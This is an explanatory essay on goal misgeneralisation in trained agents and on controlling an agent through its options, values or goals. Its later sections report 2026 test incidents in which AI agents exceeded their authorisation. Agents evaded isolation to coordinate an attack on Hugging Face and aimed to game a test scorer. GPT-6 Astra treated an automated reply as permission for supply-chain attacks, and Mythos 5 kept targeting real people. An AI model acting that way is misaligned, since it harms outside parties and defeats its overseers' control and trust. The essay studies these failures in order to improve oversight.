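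The study used 298 agents. Twelve one-stage agents were each trained on a different goal, and 96 two-stage agents were copies of these, trained further on a second goal that was red or black. The other 190 agents were trained with a distracting object in the maze.

The tests added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. The researchers placed each agent in 100 mazes for every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

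#### What the agents preferred

Brown and Young count an agent's preferences as coherent if they fit the noisily rational model described earlier, with one score for each object in place of βQ. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each percentage corresponds to a score difference of 1, so A and C differ by 2, and the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.7% of those remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

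Training rewarded the agents only for reaching one object at a time, so it gave them no incentive to form consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. The result is good evidence that both skills and goals can carry over to new situations in an orderly way.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross mostly sought crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mostly sought red objects. Black had the weakest effect, perhaps because the walls were also black.

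Agents kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained first on another red object and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

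#### How the predictions work

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. With some complications left out, it works as follows. Each colour and shape has a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the two. Training on a goal raises its total value to a fixed target. The colour and the shape share the increase in proportion to their salience, so the increase for feature i is

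(target − current value of the goal) × kᵢ / (k_colour + k_shape),

where k is the salience.

Suppose the target is 4, the salience of crosses is 3, and the salience of both red and diamonds is 1. All values start at 0.

| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
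| Red cross, then red diamond | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 2 because it is red. The second stage has to add only 2 more, with 0.5 going to red and 1.5 to crosses. The agent therefore values crosses half as much as it would have with no earlier training. Reversing the order gives crosses a value of 3. If the two goals had no feature in common, the order would make no difference, and Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order in those cases.

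In the complete model, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. The model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. The table compares its errors with those of simpler models. An error of zero would mean a perfect prediction of how often an agent reaches each object or neither.

| Model | Error on all agents | Error on held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
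|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Ignores all but the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The complete model picked the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut comparisons. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young rescaled the results to leave out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Much of the model's success therefore comes from predicting whether an agent will pursue anything. Both figures come from agents that the researchers had used to fit the model, but its error on held-out training histories was almost as low.

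Knowing every goal that one of these agents trained on helps a lot in predicting what it will do. The order in which it trained on them adds little on average, although it can matter greatly for a particular pair. An engineer who looks only at the latest stage of training will miss preferences left over from earlier stages.

The study used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and it trained each agent only once, in at most two stages. It found that shape matters more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues saw the opposite with the yellow gem, so which feature matters more probably depends on the set-up. Brown and Young hope to extend the method to language models, which also go through several stages of training, but those models' goals may not divide into features as neatly as a red cross divides into colour and shape.

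### Training on the levels that reveal the goal

If an engineer can't predict which goal an agent will learn, she can try to remove the ambiguity from its training. Adding a few levels in which the possible goals require different behaviour may not be enough. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese that is in the top left corner in 99% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns a reward of 1 in those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average is 0.01 below the maximum. Training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum may therefore produce this mouse. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves this in general for training that maximises average return.

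The paper proposes minimising the worst *regret* instead. A policy's regret in a level is the best return any policy could earn there minus the return that policy earns. The mouse that ignores the cheese has a regret of 0 in ordinary mazes but about 1 in the unusual ones. An adversary searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them, so the unusual mazes become common in training until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. If the agent's worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. This guarantee assumes that the adversary can choose any level that might occur in deployment and that the agent can see the whole level.

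The experiments varied the share of revealing levels in three kinds of maze. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were revealing, both in the mazes with cheese in the corner and in those with keys and chests. In the third kind, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. So although randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels worked in CoinRun, that share isn't enough in every environment.

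With cheese in the corner, every version of regret-based training worked when 1% of levels were revealing, and some versions worked with fewer. The most advanced version makes new levels by editing existing ones and uses a separate program to calculate the best possible return exactly. This version was robust in all three kinds of maze at every positive share of revealing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

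Such exact calculations are seldom possible outside small mazes. A more realistic version uses the highest return the agent has earned in a level as an estimate of the best possible return. In the mazes with keys and chests, this estimate combined with level editing did worse than ordinary training. The revealing levels contain few chests, so the agent rarely earns a high return there by chance, and the adversary underestimates the regret in those levels.

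The adversary also can't select revealing levels unless they occur in the original mix or its edits can create them. The reward has to be correct on those levels too. If a designer wrote a reward function that rewarded the agent for reaching the corner, an agent that went there and ignored the cheese would have no regret.

### Matching forecasts to observations

Suppose our robot arrives in a new building and drives past an open door with a charging point behind it. What it will do next depends on why it drove past.

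If its goal is separable from its skills, it may be pursuing something else competently. Blocking its path should then make it find another way to the same destination. If its skills and goal are entangled in local habits, it will do well in places that resemble the old building and fail unevenly elsewhere, and no single destination will explain its movements. If it doesn't represent going through the door as an option, it will do nothing about the charging point until something makes that option salient. (An agent can also represent an option that doesn't exist, in which case it may keep pushing against a wall, as Zhao's delusional planners show.)

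| Observation | Forecast it fits best |
|---|---|
| The CoinRun agent runs through the end wall | Competent pursuit of a wrong goal |
| Maze agents have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects | Competent pursuit of a learned goal |
| People adapt better to new rewards than to new sequences | Local habits |
| An agent tries to reach keys on the inventory display | Local habits |
| Maze agents ignore most unfamiliar objects | Inaction |

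CoinRun levels run from left to right, so an agent with a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would behave in much the same way as one that wanted to reach the far right. This makes the CoinRun observation weaker evidence of a goal than Brown and Young's maze results. In the mazes, the agent and the objects start in random places among new walls, so no fixed direction of travel would produce consistent choices. When the goal changed between stages, the agents' reward fell but usually recovered quickly, which suggests that they kept their ability to navigate and only had to learn a new target. For some agents, reward didn't fall because the new goal had a feature that they already sought.

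The evidence for inaction is the hardest to interpret. Agents trained on a wider variety of features ignored fewer objects, perhaps because they recognised more objects as possible targets. But the agents may have represented every object as reachable and placed no value on most of them. Brown and Young's scores don't show which explanation is right, since the agent would wander until the episode ends in either case.

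If a robot that understands language doesn't use a charging point behind a door, an experimenter could test whether it overlooked the option or lacked a reason to take it. She could tell one copy of the robot only that there is a charging point behind the door, and another only that its battery must be full by noon. If only the first copy goes in, the robot already had a reason to charge but had overlooked the option. If only the second goes in, it knew about the charging point but had lacked a reason to use it. Asking the robot to use the charging point wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because the request both mentions the option and gives a reason to take it.

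## Controlling an agent through its options, values or goals

An engineer who wants to change an agent's behaviour can change which actions it has, how it values them, or what goal it pursues. Each method needs different things to be separable inside the agent.

### An assistant that loses its email tool

Suppose that every evening the office building's assistant uses its email tool to send the staff a notice about the next day's repairs. It could also post the notice on an online noticeboard, which fewer people check. The manager has also left her mailbox open on a shared computer that the assistant can operate, but nobody has permitted it to send anything from there.

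One version of the assistant gives a value of 10 to the staff receiving the notice in time, while another gives the same value to calling the email tool, whether or not anyone receives anything.

| Route | Chance the notice arrives in time | Has the manager permitted it? | Value if the assistant wants delivery | Value if it wants to call the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool | 0.95 | Yes | 9.5 | 10 |
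| Manager's mailbox | 0.9 | No | 9 | 0 |
| Noticeboard | 0.6 | Yes | 6 | 0 |

Both versions of the agent use the email tool every evening, so an observer can't tell them apart until the engineer disables it. The version whose goal is delivery then looks for another route and picks the manager's mailbox. The other version stops, because its goal is to call the tool and no other action serves that goal.

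This depends on exactly what the second version values. If it valued sending emails by any means, it would also use the manager's mailbox. An assistant that stops may still value getting the notice delivered but not represent another way to do it.

The engineer now wants to keep the assistant out of the manager's mailbox. She has four ways to try.

| Change | What must be separable | How it can fail |
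|---|---|---|
| Block the mailbox from outside | Nothing inside the agent | The agent finds another route to the same outcome |
| Delete the mailbox from the options the agent represents | This option from the agent's other knowledge | The agent loses related skills or rediscovers the mailbox |
| Penalise using the mailbox | The value of the act from the value of its outcome | A more important outcome outweighs the penalty |
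| Replace the goal | The goal from the agent's skills | The old goal persists, or the new one favours the same means |

### Changing the options

Software can block the assistant's access to the mailbox whatever happens inside the model, so blocking is the most dependable way to prevent that one action. But to predict what the assistant will do instead, the engineer has to know what it values and which other routes it can find.

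A developer could edit an AI assistant's model so that it no longer represents an open mailbox as an option. If the model stores this option together with its general knowledge of mailboxes, the edit may leave the assistant unable to help a user find a lost message. Even an edit that removes only the option may not last, since the assistant could detect the open mailbox again the next time it processes the screen.

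Both methods cover only the routes that the engineer has thought of, and a more capable agent may find others. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without planting any routes for attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This suggests that blocking a given set of routes may contain one model but not its successor. AISI had asked the models to attack the network, so the result isn't evidence of disobedience. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because no human defenders responded and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

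Adding an option is sometimes more effective than removing one. If the engineer made the noticeboard alert everyone's phone, the chance of success from posting there might rise to 0.95. Posting would then be worth 9.5, and the assistant that wants delivery would prefer it to the manager's mailbox. However, a general-purpose option opens up many others. In one test, AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, according to OpenAI's account. Some agents used the connection against real people and organisations.

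### Changing the values

Suppose the engineer gives the mailbox a penalty of 4. Its value falls to 9 − 4 = 5, which is less than the 6 for the noticeboard, so the assistant posts the notice there. But if delivering a notice about a gas leak is worth 20, the mailbox is worth 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14 and the noticeboard 0.6 × 20 = 12, so the assistant uses the mailbox. To prevent this when delivery is worth V, the penalty has to be larger than 0.9V − 0.6V = 0.3V, so a penalty large enough for routine notices can be too small for urgent ones.

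The penalty also has to cover the right actions. If it covers only the manager's mailbox, the assistant can still use her deputy's mailbox without penalty. If the assistant stores finished Q-values in a network, lowering the value of using the mailbox may also lower the value of similar actions, including using the permitted email tool once it works again. If the engineer applies the penalty through training, the assistant may learn to avoid the shared computer instead of other people's accounts, which is another form of goal misgeneralisation.

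### Changing the goal

The engineer could instead give the assistant the goal of making sure the manager knows whether the notice went out. If the email tool fails, the assistant can meet that goal by telling her, so it has no reason to look for another way to reach the staff.

To change an agent's goal inside its network, an engineer has to find and edit whatever represents that goal, as in proposals to retarget a model's search. The engineer also has to avoid leaving a copy of the old goal elsewhere in the network.

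Even successfully changing the assistant's goal may not keep it out of the manager's mailbox, because many goals benefit from the same means. If the new goal were to collect replies from the staff, the mailbox would be as useful as before. The goal could include a condition, such as delivering the notice by a route the manager permits, but the assistant would then need an accurate representation of what she permits.

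### Building the parts separately

Engineers might avoid some of these difficulties by building an agent from separate components. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, in *Decomposing agency*, divide what an agent needs into goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity, which is the capacity to act. For example, someone might want a cup of tea, know where the kettle is, be able to work out that she should go downstairs, and have the hands and legs to do it.

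A person combines goals, situational awareness, planning and the ability to act, but people often get some of these from others. A doctor who diagnoses an illness and prescribes medicine to take at home supplies situational awareness and a plan, while the patient supplies the goal and takes the medicine. An employee who builds a website to a brief does some of the planning and all of the work without necessarily knowing why the company wants the site. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas argue that AI could take this division further, with a system providing useful plans for a user's goals without having goals of its own.

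For the office assistant, the manager would keep the goal in a written file, so she could change it without retraining anything. One component would report on the state of the building, another would propose steps, and a third would carry out only the steps she permits. If the second component proposed using her mailbox, the third could block that step.

Many language-model agents already have part of this structure, because the model receives a written goal and acts through separate software tools. But a single model still interprets the goal, assesses the situation and makes the plan.

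Dividing the work has drawbacks. The components have to pass information to one another, and a planner can't take into account whose mailbox is open if it hasn't received that information. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect that the software connecting the parts, which they call scaffolding, could limit how well such systems work. There may also be no time to consult another component. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi making split-second decisions to avoid accidents. But separate components might be easier to inspect and replace.

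A more serious objection is that training may give a component what its designers left out. Suppose engineers train the planner by rewarding plans that users accept. It may learn to infer a user's situation from the wording of a request, and to favour plans that sound good over plans that work, because doing so increases its reward. It would then have some situational awareness and something like a goal. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas acknowledge that it may be hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally including something goal-directed.

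They point out that people can plan without the corresponding desire, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar might get in. This is a reason to think planning can be separated from desire, but it doesn't show that training would separate them. Engineers may also have an incentive to train the components together, since Yu and colleagues' robot did better when it learned affordances and movements jointly. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly suggests that there may be pressures towards agency even under Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which advanced AI need not be agentic by default.

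The assembled system may also behave like an agent even when none of its parts does. A reader of *Decomposing agency* objects that connecting a question-answering system to one that acts could produce a harmful optimiser, for example in content recommendation, even if the combination had little situational awareness. Engineers would therefore have to test the whole system as well as each component. They could disable the email tool and see whether the combined assistant tries to reach the same goal another way.

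### Possible, useful and authorised actions

Sending the notice through the manager's mailbox is possible and useful, but not authorised. The email tool remains authorised after it breaks, but using it is no longer possible. Printing the notice and filing it in a drawer may be possible and authorised, but it wouldn't be useful because the notice wouldn't reach anyone.

The building and the assistant's abilities determine which actions are possible. Which actions are useful depends on these and on the assistant's goal. The manager decides which actions are authorised. One sentence from her can permit the assistant to use her mailbox, without changing what the mailbox does or how many people would read the notice. A world model that accurately predicts the result of sending a message may therefore contain no information about whether she has given permission.

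People can't list every permitted action in advance. *Agency in humans and AI* describes the usual arrangement, in which people supply an end goal and some constraints and leave the AI system to work out the means. The agent then has to extend a few instructions to cases that nobody mentioned.

An agent that has done this correctly could drop unauthorised actions before it compares its options, or it could compare them all and count a lack of permission as a penalty. The two designs may behave identically until the stakes rise. In the gas-leak example, an assistant with a fixed penalty uses the mailbox, while one that has already ruled out the mailbox uses the noticeboard.

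### Agents that left their task in 2026

In 2026, several AI agents took actions that their tasks didn't authorise. The cases below come from cybersecurity tests, where the agents' job was to attack something and testers had often switched off safeguards that the models' public versions have. The rates therefore don't indicate how often an ordinary office assistant would take unauthorised actions.

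#### The Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag, but some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets.

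The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that declined to take part. Another asked the group whether it could email a real person, and dropped the plan when a second agent vetoed it, even though the second agent had no official authority.

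The investigators used an AI system to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the program that scored the test, though the investigators didn't have time to check the sorting in detail. By then, agents on the message board had found a way to work out the flags, but they believed the scorer would reject any flag not captured through the specified flaw. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so submitting the flags would have earned full marks.

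A false belief about the scorer had therefore made the attack look useful to the agents. Correcting that belief might have removed much of their reason to attack Hugging Face without changing their goals, although they would still have cheated on the test. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Someone who assumed that each agent valued only its own score would not have predicted this.

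#### AISI's tests

In the test with internet access, AISI ran one task 122 times. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *Mythos 5、サプライチェーン攻撃を仕掛ける* (田渕, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, and that both of Sol's actions came from a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs.

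AISI had intended to authorise attacks only on the simulated network, but it hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. A mistake in some prompts also made the task impossible to complete by legitimate means. These faults don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also took unauthorised actions in runs where the task was solvable.

In September, AISI published results from simulations that tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people's systems rely on. The simulations had no access to real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an attack that AISI hadn't authorised.

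| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often requested permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never requested permission. Astra's requests suggest that it could distinguish actions it was able to take from actions it was permitted to take, but it accepted very weak evidence of permission.

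The rates reflect both willingness to attack and ability to finish. If Astra and Sol had each tried in 40% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, their rates would have been almost the same as those observed. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra carried out various kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models. The models may also have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

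OpenAI, however, says in its safety overview for Astra that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks with 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's findings could both be correct. AISI's simulation gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which made a forbidden route more useful than in most everyday tasks. A model could break rules less often in general but more often when a rule blocks its only promising route.

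OpenAI has since suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models.

### Do models represent authorisation separately?

An agent that takes an unauthorised action may not represent authorisation at all, may wrongly believe it has permission, or may know it lacks permission but give that fact little weight. The action would be the same in all three cases.

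One way to distinguish them is to change the information a model had at some point in an incident and rerun it from there. Anthropic did this when it analysed incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the model could reach it and the name matched. In effect, it treated a possible action as an authorised one. AISI ran similar tests on its own incident with Mythos 5, which The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes.

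| Model and incident | Information added | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic's tests | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Much less frequent |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's tests | Clearer signs that the systems were real | Little change until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Mythos 5, AISI's test | The target is a real person unconnected with the test | No reduction |

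The Opus 4.7 result is the best evidence here that information about authorisation can change a model's behaviour while the action remains possible. But a clue that a company isn't part of the exercise also suggests that the flag isn't there, so it may instead have changed the model's behaviour by making the attack look less useful. Testers could rule this out by telling the model that the unauthorised system contains the flag.

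Mythos 5 sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then proceeded. This could mean that it represented the harm and gave it little weight, or that whatever produced its answer had little influence on its actions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns from one point in AISI's incident, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

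A model's written reasoning can't show which explanation is right. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. Its analysis of Mythos 5's activations weakly suggested that some of the model's statements didn't match its internal state. AISI also concluded that written reasoning is not enough to identify what caused the model's behaviour. METR wants independent investigators to examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

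No published study seems to have probed a model separately for whether an action is feasible and whether it is authorised. In ordinary use, most tools a model is given both work and are permitted by the developer, so a model could learn a single signal for both properties. To test this, researchers would need all four combinations of working or broken tools and permitted or forbidden ones. They could train one probe to detect working tools and another to detect permitted tools, then check that each probe's reading stays the same when only the other property changes.

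She could then steer the model towards "forbidden" while it considers a working, permitted tool. If it declined to use the tool but still correctly said that the tool worked, this would be evidence that steering can change what the model represents as allowed without changing what it represents as possible. If it began to say that the tool was broken, the steering would have changed both.
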